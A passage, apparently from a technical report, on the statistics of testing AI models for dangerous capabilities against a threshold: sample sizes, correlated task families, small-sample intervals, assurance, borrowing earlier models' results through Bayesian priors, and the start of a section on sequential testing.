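Here α is the type I error rate, the risk of clearing a model whose rate is exactly at the threshold, and β is the risk of failing to clear a model whose rate is *p*₁. If both are 5%, both *z* values are 1.645. The table shows the result for a threshold of 20%.

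| True success rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 46 |
| 10% | 133 |
| 15% | 621 |
| 18% | 4,160 |

The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation can require a few more items. Going from 10% to 15% multiplies the sample size by 4.7. Halving the distance to the threshold accounts for a factor of 4, and the change in variance accounts for a factor of 1.17.

An evaluator who takes *p*₁ from the predecessor will choose 133 items, which is far too few if the new model's true rate is 15%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for safety-related uses, bases its planning on a failure rate of about half the permitted limit. The same convention would give 10% here, but there is no particular reason to expect a new model's rate to be half the limit.

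### More items or more runs per item

A single result varies for two reasons: some items are harder than others, and the model does not always get the same result on the same item. If we call the two variances σ²_between and σ²_within, the standard error of the success rate with *n* items and *K* runs per item is

√((σ²_between + σ²_within/*K*)/*n*)

Suppose the model's success rate is 20%, which makes the total variance 0.16, and suppose 0.10 of that is between items and 0.06 within them. The table compares ways to allocate runs.

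| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error, all tasks of this kind | Standard error, these items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

Ten times as many runs on the same 200 items barely improve the estimate for the class, and even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.2 points. New items are much more useful if the evaluator can get them. When items are expensive to write, the most economical number of runs per item is

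*K* = √((cost of an item/cost of a run) × (σ²_within/σ²_between))

With the variances above, this comes to 2 or 3 runs per item if a new item costs ten times as much as a run, and about 8 if it costs a hundred times as much. An evaluator who already has a large bank of items should run each one once.

To estimate the two variances, the evaluator can run the model twice on a small set of items. Half the share of items on which the two runs disagree is an estimate of the within-item variance. If the runs disagree on 12% of items, that variance is about 0.06. Subtracting it from *p*(1 − *p*) leaves the variance between items.

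Some evaluators try to remove the within-item variance by lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn within-item variance into variance between items. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes either 0 or 100%. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

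### Families of related tasks

The formulas so far assume independent items, but many tests contain families of related tasks, such as several questions about one text. A model that solves one member of a family is then more likely to solve the others. If each family has *m* tasks and the correlation between results in the same family is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

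1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With five tasks per family and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The test that needed 133 independent tasks now needs 399, or 80 families. Adding more tasks to existing families soon stops helping. At this correlation, 20 families cannot provide more information than 40 independent tasks, however many tasks each family has.

The effect is often large. Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared standard errors with and without the correction on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 texts, the corrected standard error was three times as large. It was 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

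Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether evaluators can predict this loss of precision. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one problem from each, and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 problems from each. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the model's score on the whole pool 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

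Evaluators usually correct for correlation within task families after the test, by estimating it from the results. This fails when there are few families. With 10 templates, confidence intervals corrected this way contained the true score 85% of the time. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one project contains no information about differences between projects. Intervals widened using a correlation from outside the test did much better, containing the true single-attempt success rate 93% to 98% of the time in these tests with few families.

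On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 projects, results from 10 earlier AI systems predicted how much precision a typical other system would lose. The median error was 3% or less as long as the test covered at least two projects. Results from three earlier systems were almost as good. Earlier results are therefore useful for predicting this loss even when earlier success rates are a poor guide to a new system's.

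But Qiu warns that the correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Across 129 systems, the correlation within projects mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. A much stronger model may have learned a technique that solves every task in some families, which would raise the correlation. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using only one task per family. If the tasks aren't labeled by family, a program can group them by the similarity of their text, as Llewellyn and colleagues did for attack prompts.

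### Comparing the new model with its predecessor

Sometimes the evaluator also wants to know how much the new model has gained, for example to update a trend. If both models attempt the same items, differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Suppose the new model solves a share *b* of the items that its predecessor fails, and fails a share *c* that its predecessor solves. The variance of the difference on one item is then

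*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²

If the predecessor solves 10% of the items and the new model 20%, with *b* = 13% and *c* = 3%, the variance is 0.15. With separate samples of items, it would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. To detect this 10-point gain with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs 118 shared items instead of 197 for each model.

Planners need a guess for *b* and *c*, which they usually base on earlier comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found from more than 100,000 pairs of models that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference on most benchmarks is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate of either model. If *p* is 20%, the variance is about 0.16, and the example would need 126 items.

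Wang derived the rule from models with similar scores, so it may not hold after a capability jump. Pairing also reduces the variance less after such a jump. If the new model solves 60% of the items, up from 10%, and 1% of all items were solved only by its predecessor, pairing reduces the variance from 0.33 to 0.27. That is an 18% reduction, compared with 40% in the previous example. The smaller reduction matters little, because a gain of 50 points is easy to detect anyway.

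Repeated runs are more useful in paired comparisons than in estimating one model's success rate. Similar models tend to fail on the same items, so pairing cancels most of the variance between items, and the rest comes mainly from models answering the same item differently from run to run. According to Wang, if two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a significant difference between their scores requires a gap of 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs.

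Published sample sizes need checking too. Miller calculates that a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the two models' scores. But the example assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between models, which gives a variance of 1/12 and a sample size of 727 questions.

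Pairing does not make the estimate of the new model's own success rate more precise. The developer's rule compares that rate with a fixed 20%, so the sample sizes in the earlier table still apply.

### Intervals for small tests

Miller recommends the textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with a known true success rate and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. If a model solves all the questions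 or none of them, the interval has zero width.

This could lead to a wrong decision in a small test. Suppose the model in the running example solves 1 of 20 items. The textbook interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which seems to rule out the 20% threshold. The *Wilson interval*, which uses the variance at each possible true rate instead of at the observed rate, runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. An exact calculation supports the Wilson interval here. A model with a true rate of 20% would solve at most one item 6.9% of the time, so the developer cannot clear the model at the 5% level.

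For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe but usually wider than necessary. For families of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the families had the right coverage at every sample size. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true success rates were drawn from the same prior that the analysis used. When the researchers drew the rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage was still generally no worse than that of the textbook interval.

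### Planning for the worst case

An evaluator without a reliable past variance can assume the worst case. In the formula for the margin of error, this means using a variance of 0.25. For related tasks, it means assuming a correlation of 1 and counting each family of tasks as one item. Both assumptions protect against choosing too small a sample, and the first requires few extra items.

The distance to the threshold has no such worst case, because the required sample grows without limit as the true rate approaches 20%. But the evaluator does not have to predict the distance. *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* (Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways planners of drug trials choose the effect their test should detect. They can use the effect they think likely, which requires past evidence, or the smallest effect that would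 matter to patients, which does not.

Under the second approach, the developer decides which models it most wants to spare from unnecessary safeguards. If it only needs to reliably clear models with a success rate of 10% or less, it needs 133 items. If it also wants to reliably clear models at 15%, it needs 621. The choice depends on the cost of the safeguards and the items, not on the predecessor's results. A drawback, as Kunzmann and colleagues note, is that the smallest effect that matters is sometimes too small for any affordable test to detect.

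### Internal pilots

Another option is to start the test and use the first results to set the sample size. Medical statisticians call this an *internal pilot*, a design that Wittes and Brittain proposed in 1990. The planners first calculate a provisional sample size from their best guesses. Partway through, they estimate the *nuisance parameters*, quantities such as the variance that affect the sample size but are not what the trial is meant to measure. They then recalculate the sample size and continue. *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* explains that the final analysis includes the pilot data.

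Suppose the evaluator has families of five tasks and guesses a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the 133 items become 240, or 48 families. After 20 families, the estimated correlation is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, and the evaluator extends the test to 80 families. Such a correction is worthwhile only if the pilot is large enough. In Qiu's mathematics experiment, when pilots used 6 original questions, errors in the predicted loss of precision were mostly between −38% and +20%. With 15 or more questions, the errors mostly stayed within 16%.

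The success rate itself is harder to use in this way. In a drug trial with a yes-or-no outcome, statisticians can estimate the variance from the overall success rate without knowing who received which treatment, so they learn how much the results vary but not whether the drug works. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (2025) proposes such a *blinded* method. An evaluator who tests one model against a threshold cannot estimate the variance without seeing how the model is doing, because the success rate determines the variance and is also the quantity being tested.

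Adjusting the sample size after seeing that rate can raise the type I error rate. Suppose the evaluator clears the model if it solves 13 or fewer of 100 items, and otherwise runs another 100 and applies the usual 5% cutoff to all 200. A model exactly at the threshold then passes about 7% of the time. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that international guidance on adaptive drug trials requires stricter precautions when planners adjust the sample size after seeing the effect. The evaluator can use a corrected cutoff, as some medical trials do, or leave the pilot out of the final test. With 40 pilot items and a fresh sample for the decision, the error rate stays at 5% whatever the pilot shows, but the evaluator needs 40 extra items. Evaluators who want to check the results repeatedly need a stopping rule designed for that.

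### Assurance

Ordinary power calculations assume a single true success rate. *Assurance* averages the power over a prior for the rate:

assurance = ∫ P(the test clears the model | *p*) π(*p*) d*p*

where π(*p*) is the prior density. Planners can also put a prior on other unknowns, such as the correlation within families.

In the running example, the trend forecast allowed for a jump and gave the new model a 47% chance of a success rate of at least 20%. The table shows what this forecast implies for tests of different sizes, assuming independent items and a type I error rate of at most 5%.

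| Items | Chance that the test clears the model | Same, if the true rate is below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 45% |
| 200 | 31% | 58% |
| 621 | 41% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 81% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 91% |

The middle column shows the assurance, which is the overall chance of success. It cannot get much above 53%, the prior probability that the model is below the threshold, so no test is large enough to give 80% assurance. Kunzmann and colleagues therefore distinguish assurance from *expected power*, the average power over only the cases where there is a relevant effect to find. The last column shows the expected power if every rate below 20% counts as relevant, which is about 80% with 1,000 items.

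Assurance can show a developer that a planned test is unlikely to be worth its cost. A planner who carried over the predecessor's results unchanged, as a Beta(11, 91) prior, would give the 100-item test a 75% chance of clearing the new model, but under the trend forecast the chance is 24%. The developer might then prepare the stricter safeguards straight away or pay for a larger test.

The required sample size depends heavily on the prior. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2026) describes a stroke trial for which an ordinary power calculation gave a sample size of 894 patients. Reaching 90% assurance required 1,650 patients under one expert's prior and 4,800 under another's. AI experts may disagree at least as much about a model that could be much more capable than its predecessor.

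A bad prior does less harm here than in an estimate of the success rate, because the evaluator uses it only to choose the sample size. The final test still clears a model at or above the threshold at most 5% of the time, but it will have too little power if the prior is too optimistic.

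## Letting earlier results enter the estimate

When earlier results enter the estimate itself, and not only the choice of sample size, a bad prior can lead the developer to clear a model it should not clear. Evaluators might still accept this risk if each task is expensive, because old results cost nothing to reuse. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they have few patients and a completed trial of a similar treatment. In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) counted 218 methods for reusing results in this way, 184 of them Bayesian, though most of the 218 are variations on a few ideas.

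Suppose the evaluator in the running example can run the new model on only 20 tasks, once each. The predecessor solved 10 of 100. The calculations that follow consider two possible results for the new model, 12 successes, which would mean a large jump, and 6, which would mean a moderate one.

### Five ways to borrow

**Full pooling** treats the old and new results as one test. Starting from a uniform prior, *s* successes in the 20 new runs give

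*p* ~ Beta(1 + 10 + *s*, 1 + 90 + 20 − *s*)

Pooling the old and new results assumes that both models have the same success rate. After the new model solves 12 of its 20 tasks (60%), the posterior is Beta(23, 99), with a mean of 18.9%. The estimate is still below the 20% threshold because the old results outnumber the new ones five to one.

**The power prior** discounts the old results. The evaluator raises their likelihood *L* to a power δ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by an initial prior π₀:

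π(*p*) ∝ *L*(*p*; old results)^δ × π₀(*p*)

With a uniform π₀, this gives Beta(1 + 10δ, 1 + 90δ). Each old result then counts as a fraction δ of a new one, so with δ = 0.2 the predecessor's 100 results count as 20. The method still assumes that the two models share one success rate. Discounting widens the prior, but its peak stays at 10%.

The evaluator can also estimate δ from the agreement between old and new results. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* why this requires an extra step. Suppose the evaluator considers all values of δ equally plausible and multiplies this prior by the formula above without that step. Before the new model has run, δ = 0 then receives more weight than δ = 1. The difference is a factor of about 100 if *L* is the probability of 10 successes in any order. It is more than 10¹⁵ if *L* is the probability of the exact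 sequence of successes and failures, although the sequence contains no more information about the success rate. Dividing by the integral of *L*^δ × π₀ over *p* removes this artefact.

**The commensurate prior** gives each model its own success rate. If θ is the log-odds of success, then

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, *d*²)

where *d* is the typical difference between the two models. A small *d* means heavy borrowing. The method assumes that the new model is as likely to be worse than the old one as to be better. Its default settings can also be far too confident for AI. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, describe software whose setting for heavy borrowing corresponds to *d* = 0.07. The gain of 0.81 that takes a model from a 10% success rate to 20% is more than eleven times as large. Chen and colleagues advise users to check the defaults for each problem.

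**A hierarchical model** extends this to several earlier versions. It treats all versions, including the new one, as draws from one population:

θ_*v* ~ Normal(μ, ω²) for every version *v*

The hierarchical model estimates the mean μ and the spread ω across versions from the data, and a larger spread means less borrowing. It assumes that the versions are exchangeable. With a single predecessor and no prior information about μ, the model is equivalent to a commensurate prior with *d*² = 2ω². Two versions provide little information about the spread, so the amount of borrowing in that case depends mostly on the evaluator's prior for ω.

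**The robust mixture prior**, which Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, proposed for medical trials, combines a prior based on history with a vague one:

π(*p*) = *w* × Beta(11, 91) + (1 − *w*) × Beta(1, 1)

The assumption is that the old results are either fully relevant, with probability *w*, or irrelevant. The new results then change the weight on history to

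*w*′ = *w* × *m*_old / (*w* × *m*_old + (1 − *w*) × *m*_vague)

where *m*_old and *m*_vague are the probabilities that the two components gave to the observed number of successes before the test. The component that predicted the result better gains weight.

The table compares the estimates.

| Method | Estimate after 6 of 20 | Estimate after 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| New results only, uniform prior | 32% | 59% |
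| Full pooling | 14% | 19% |
| Power prior, δ = 0.2 | 21% | 36% |
| Commensurate prior, *d* = 0.2 | about 15% | about 25% |
| Commensurate prior, *d* = 1 | about 25% | about 50% |
| Robust mixture prior, *w* = 0.8 | 21% | 59% |

Real trials also show how much the method matters. Tomlinson, Al-Khafaji and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian methods*, planned a 150-patient trial of a blood-filtering treatment for septic shock and had data on 179 similar patients from an earlier trial. They considered a possible fall in mortality from 44% to 37%. With that result, the probability that the treatment helps would be 80% if they ignored the earlier trial, 90% if they used a commensurate prior, and 96% if they gave the earlier results a fixed weight of 75%.

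They plan to publish the result for every weight from 0 to 100%, so that readers can see how much it depends on earlier data. An evaluator can do the same with the power prior. After 12 successes, the estimate falls below 20% only if the old results have a weight above 86%, which few people would defend for a new frontier model. After 6 successes, a weight of 26% is enough to bring the estimate below 20%.

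### When new results contradict the prior

A *prior-data conflict* occurs when the new results would be very surprising if the prior were right. If the new model's success rate really came from Beta(11, 91), it would solve 12 or more of 20 tasks about three times in a million. The vague component gives every number of successes from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1 in 21. After 12 successes, the robust prior's weight on history therefore drops from 80% to about 0.02%, and the estimate is almost the same as one based on the new results alone.

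After 6 successes the conflict is milder. The historical prior gives a 2.6% probability of 6 or more successes, which many statisticians would treat as a warning. But the update to the mixture weights depends on the probability of exactly 6 successes, which is 1.8% under the historical component and 4.8% under the vague one. This ratio of 2.6 in favour of the vague component only reduces the historical component's weight from 80% to 60%.

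| Successes in 20 | Weight left on history | Estimate, robust prior | Estimate, new results only | Chance of 20% or more, robust prior | Same, new results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 13% | 23% | 7% | 59% |
| 6 | 60% | 21% | 32% | 38% | 89% |
| 8 | 12% | 38% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 59% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, course notes from the drug company Novartis's research institute, describes prior-data conflict as a matter of degree that analysts cannot always diagnose clearly. Four to six successes in 20 is an intermediate case.

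The answer after 6 successes also depends on choices for which the evaluator has little evidence. If the initial weight on history is 50% instead of 80%, the chance that the rate is 20% or more rises from 38% to 66%. A uniform vague component spreads its probability over results nobody expects, such as 19 successes, which leaves rather little for 6 successes. Replacing it with Beta(3, 7), which describes a model that solves roughly 7% to 60% of the tasks, lowers the final weight on history from 60% to 40%.

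### Moderate jumps are the most dangerous

Suppose the developer skips the stricter safeguards if the posterior probability that the rate is 20% or more is below 5%. The table shows how often each analysis would clear models of different strength after 20 runs.

| Analysis | Clears the model after at most | True rate 10% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New results only | 0 successes | 12% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
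| Robust prior, *w* = 0.8 | 3 successes | 87% | 41% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| Full pooling | 6 successes | 99.8% | 91% | 61% | 0.6% |

Borrowing earlier results makes the test far more useful for a model that has not improved. The test hardly ever clears a model that solves 60% of the tasks, because the new results obviously conflict with the predecessor's. Borrowing does harm between these extremes, when a model's success rate has doubled or tripled. Such a model is above the threshold, but 20 runs often produce results that an evaluator could mistake for the predecessor's.

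More runs of the new model narrow this dangerous range but don't remove it. If the new model solves 30 of 100 tasks, the robust prior's weight on earlier results falls to 5%. If it solves 20 of 100, which is exactly the threshold, the weight stays at 82% and the estimate is 16%.

Because the predecessor is weaker, using its results makes the test more likely to miss a dangerous capability than to report one that isn't there. In a typical drug trial, the error can go in either direction because new patients may respond better or worse than the old ones. A developer that carries over old results therefore assumes what the test was supposed to check, that nothing important has changed.

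The evaluator can reduce this bias by centring the prior on the trend forecast. The estimate after 6 successes is then about 25%, and the chance that the rate is at or above the threshold rises from 47% to about 74%. The predecessor's results still contribute, since the forecast starts from them.

### No free gain in power

Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that for many common tests, no borrowing rule can have more power than the best test that ignores history if the evaluator strictly limits the type I error rate. This includes adaptive methods, which seem to offer the benefits of borrowing without the risk because they use history when it agrees with the new data and drop it when it does not.

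The theorem applies where a *uniformly most powerful* test exists. Such a test has the highest power of all tests with the same limit on type I error, for every true value that contradicts the null hypothesis. One exists when the data are a count of successes and the question is one-sided, such as whether the success rate is below 20%.

The proof relies on the old results being fixed numbers by the time the new test begins. The evaluator can therefore work out in advance which decision a borrowing rule, however complicated, will give for each possible number of new successes. This makes the rule equivalent to a list of the results for which it rejects the null hypothesis, and such a list is itself a test of the new data. If that test keeps the type I error within the limit, then by definition its power cannot exceed that of the uniformly most powerful test.

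In the running example, a model exactly at the threshold solves 3 or fewer of 20 tasks 41% of the time. Those results look like the predecessor's, so an adaptive method borrows heavily from the earlier data when it should not. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing such a model below 5%, the developer could lower the cutoff for the posterior probability from 5% to 0.3%. With the robust prior, the developer would then clear only a model that solves none of the 20 tasks, which is the same rule as without borrowing.

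Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children. The null hypothesis is that at most 20% respond. Without borrowing, the investigators reject it if 13 or more children respond, which gives a type I error rate of 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the same drug. The table shows what happens if the investigators use the adult results and still require the usual 95% posterior probability that the children's response rate exceeds 20%. The last column assumes that 30% of children respond, the same rate as in the adults.

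| Analysis | Responders needed | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with δ = 0.5, or hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Power prior with δ estimated from the data | 11 | 16% | 69% |

The investigators can bring the error back below 5% by requiring a probability of 97% to 99%, depending on the method. Each method, including the robust mixture, then needs 13 responders again, which eliminates the gain in power.

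A badly designed rule for borrowing earlier data can do worse than not borrowing at all. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues construct a rule that uses a larger adult trial, in which 30% responded, only if exactly 30% of the children respond too. With the type I error held below 5%, this rule accepts the drug if 12 children respond, rejects it if 13, 14 or 15 do, and accepts it again if 16 or more do.

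The theorem also covers many comparisons between two groups, such as one model's success rate against another's, if the test must be more likely to reject a false null hypothesis than a true one. It does not apply when the old data are still random and come from the same distribution as the new data, because the two datasets are then effectively one trial. A capability jump breaks the assumption that the distributions are the same.

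### Averaging the error over plausible models

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues recommend giving up strict control of the type I error rather than giving up borrowing. That error rate describes the worst case, in which the true rate is exactly at the threshold, but the true rate may be somewhere else. They suggest averaging the errors over a prior for the true rate. If the prior is reliable, the final decision will be wrong less often with borrowing than without it.

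The robust rule from the running example clears a model after 3 or fewer successes in 20. Its chance of clearing a model it should not clear depends heavily on the answer to that question. The table gives this chance, averaged over all models at or above the threshold.

| Assumption about the new model's rate | Average chance of wrongly clearing it |
|---|---|
| It follows the robust prior itself | 4.5% |
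| It follows the trend forecast | about 18% |
| It is exactly 20% | 41% |

The rule looks safe if its own prior is right, because under that prior, a large share of the models above the threshold are very strong and therefore easy to spot. Under the trend forecast, many more of them are only slightly above it. An evaluator should check a borrowing rule against a prior other than its own, preferably one based on the actual improvements in earlier models.

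Averaging can justify a smaller gain. Under the trend forecast, a rule that clears a model after at most one success in 20 has an average error of about 2%. Its worst-case error is 7%, slightly above the usual limit, but it raises the chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 10% from 12% to 39%.

The reply is persuasive for drug trials with few available patients, because investigators often have biological reasons to expect similar effects, and refusing to borrow may mean that no trial takes place. The reply is weaker for a new frontier model, because nobody has a well-tested prior for the size of the next gain, and the developer who chooses the prior also benefits from a favourable result. The worst-case error rate is pessimistic, but it does not depend on anyone's forecast.

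### When versions are exchangeable

Treating two models as exchangeable is reasonable if an evaluator who knew only how each was made would be equally willing to bet on either having the higher success rate. Two successive flagship models do not meet this condition, because almost everyone would bet on the newer one.

Adding more history does not repair this. Suppose three successive models, released at equal intervals, solved 2%, 5% and 10% of the tasks. A hierarchical model that treats them as exchangeable centres its prediction for the next one on the average of their log-odds, which corresponds to 4.7%. That is less than half of what the latest model achieved. If the evaluator lets the mean rise with time, so that

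θ_*v* ~ Normal(μ + γ*t*_*v*, ω²)

where *t*_*v* is the release date and γ the gain per interval, the prediction becomes 21%. The models' deviations from the trend can be exchangeable even when the models are not.

Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, distinguish two ways exchangeability between an old and a new study can fail. In *covariate shift*, the patients differ in measured characteristics such as age. In *outcome drift*, patients with the same characteristics have different outcomes. Statisticians can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to patients from the old study who resemble those in the new one, but this does not correct for outcome drift. The usual borrowing methods reduce both problems to one or a few measures of similarity, which cannot distinguish covariate shift from outcome drift.

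For AI models, a different mix of tasks or a larger token budget is a kind of covariate shift. The evaluator can largely correct for it by comparing the same tasks under the same settings. A capability jump is outcome drift, because the new model solves the same kind of task more often. Chen and colleagues give a medical parallel. Doctors become more skilled at an established treatment, so past control patients have worse outcomes than new ones would, even if the two groups match on every recorded characteristic.

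These distinctions suggest where borrowing is defensible:

- **Compressed copies.** A *quantised* model stores its parameters with less numerical precision to save computing costs. It is usually close to the original, so the original's results are a good starting point.
- **Small updates and fine-tunes.** *Fine-tuning* means further training of an existing model, for example to change its tone. If the training had nothing to do with the dangerous tasks, a fairly small *d* is reasonable. If it involved related skills, such as programming for a model tested on cyberattacks, the fine-tune may be a jump.
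- **Distilled models.** *Distillation* trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model will often be weaker than its teacher, so borrowing from the teacher tends to err towards unnecessary safeguards. Several models of similar size distilled from the same teacher are better candidates for exchangeability.
- **New generations.** A new base model, a new training method or a large increase in computing power gives the evaluator a reason to expect improvement. The old success rate should then enter through a trend, if at all.

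Version numbers are a poor guide to these categories. Opus 4.8 was numbered as a minor update, but it completed full attacks in Anthropic's Firefox test several times as often as Opus 4.7. The evaluator can instead collect past pairs of models related in the same way, such as fine-tunes and their originals, and measure how far apart their log-odds were on similar tasks. The typical difference is an estimate of *d*.

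Reliability engineers have a related problem. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers software that replaces an older system and that its developers believe to be better. It notes that engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess new ones, mainly for mechanical equipment, and that the argument is harder to make for software. If a new control system is at least as good as the old one, the old failure rate is an upper limit on the new one's. A developer testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities also needs an upper limit, but assuming the new model is at least as good as the old one only makes the old success rate a lower limit on what it can do.

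### Borrowing between AI models so far

Very little has been published on borrowing between successive versions of an AI model. No study appears to have applied these priors to dangerous-capability results from one frontier model and checked them against its successor. Several recent papers use hierarchical models for other purposes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pool results across the test items or settings of a single system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* fits one hierarchical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 kinds of agent software. This partly pools combinations with few results, but the paper does it to measure how reliable leaderboards are.

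Hariri and colleagues come closest to borrowing across versions. They suggest using results from an older version as a prior for a newer one, from an original model for its quantised copy, or from a base model for its fine-tune. They tested this only on simulated models, with eight "originals" and thousands of random "updates", each answering 30 questions. The old results helped rank the updates correctly when each update had only a few trials per question. With 16 old trials per question, the prior became a disadvantage once the updates had more trials of their own.

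Each simulated update changed the expected success rate by at most about 7 percentage points and was as likely to lower it as to raise it. The experiment therefore supports borrowing lightly from earlier results when the models are closely related, but it did not test a jump in capability.

With real models, the best prior was very weak. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used up to 31 of an AI system's results on a benchmark to predict how often it would succeed on that benchmark. They took the prior's mean from results on other benchmarks, using the same model's results where possible, and tried giving the prior different weights. They scored each version by the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

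| Mean of the prior | Weight of the prior, in results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results | 0.5 | 0.208 |
| Earlier results | 2 | 0.200 |
| Earlier results | 8 | 0.209 |
| Earlier results | 32 | 0.229 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.200 |

Earlier results worked best when given the weight of only two new results, and even then they did no better on average than a neutral starting point of 50%. Results from a direct predecessor on the same tasks should be more informative than results from other benchmarks. But full pooling in the running example gives earlier results the weight of 100 results, and this experiment does not support a weight near that size.

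Factorized Active Querying is one of several methods that use earlier models' results to estimate accuracy on a whole benchmark from a sample of its questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested some of the others on new models much stronger than the old ones, taking the old models from the bottom 50% or 70% of the ranking and the new ones from the top 30%. All but one of these methods did worse than the plain average of a random sample of questions. The exception was augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), and its advantage over the plain average was uncertain.

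Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *BayesAME*. They treated the ten best models as new, removed the next 20% to create a gap, and borrowed from a sample of the rest. Across seven benchmarks, their method was nearly always more accurate than the alternatives, including the plain average. A Bayesian version of AIPW was among the closest competitors.

The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest, because the methods that did well under a large gap have something in common. AIPW starts from the new model's own average and uses old results only to correct for an unrepresentative sample. BayesAME does the same when many questions have identical patterns of old results. It puts those questions into one group and estimates the accuracy as

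average of the new results + Σ_*b* (*N*_*b*/*N* − *n*_*b*/*n*) × μ_*b*

Here *N*_*b* of the benchmark's *N* questions and *n*_*b* of the *n* sampled questions belong to group *b*, and μ_*b* is the model's estimated accuracy on that group. If old results make every μ_*b* too low by the same amount, the errors cancel, because the fractions *N*_*b*/*N* and *n*_*b*/*n* each add up to 1 across the groups. The old models therefore affect the estimate through the relative difficulty of the questions, while the new model's results determine the estimate's overall level.

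Earlier results may still predict relative differences after a change that makes them useless for predicting absolute levels. In data on Alzheimer's disease, Huang and colleagues found that statistical models fitted to an earlier group of patients still ranked later patients well by their risk of dementia but consistently overestimated that risk.

In the running example, suppose that earlier models found a fifth of the tasks in the class much easier than the rest. By chance, 8 of the evaluator's 20 tasks are easy, twice the expected number. The new model solves 5 of these 8 and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its raw success rate is 30%, but the estimate for the whole class is 0.2 × 5/8 + 0.8 × 1/12, or about 19%. This correction also lowers the estimate, but with good reason, because the sample had too many easy tasks. If the new model had solved 5 of the 8 easy tasks and 7 of the 12 hard ones, the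 same correction would have changed its estimate only from 60% to 59%, and the predecessor's 10% would not have lowered it at all.

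## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

An evaluator who has planned 133 items and sees the new model solve 12 of the first 20 has little reason to run the other 113. A *sequential* test lets the evaluator look at results as they arrive and stop once there is enough evidence to settle the question. This suits a model of unknown strength, because the results determine the sample size. But ordinary tests and intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance, so sequential tests need different calculations.

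### Why repeated looks cause errors

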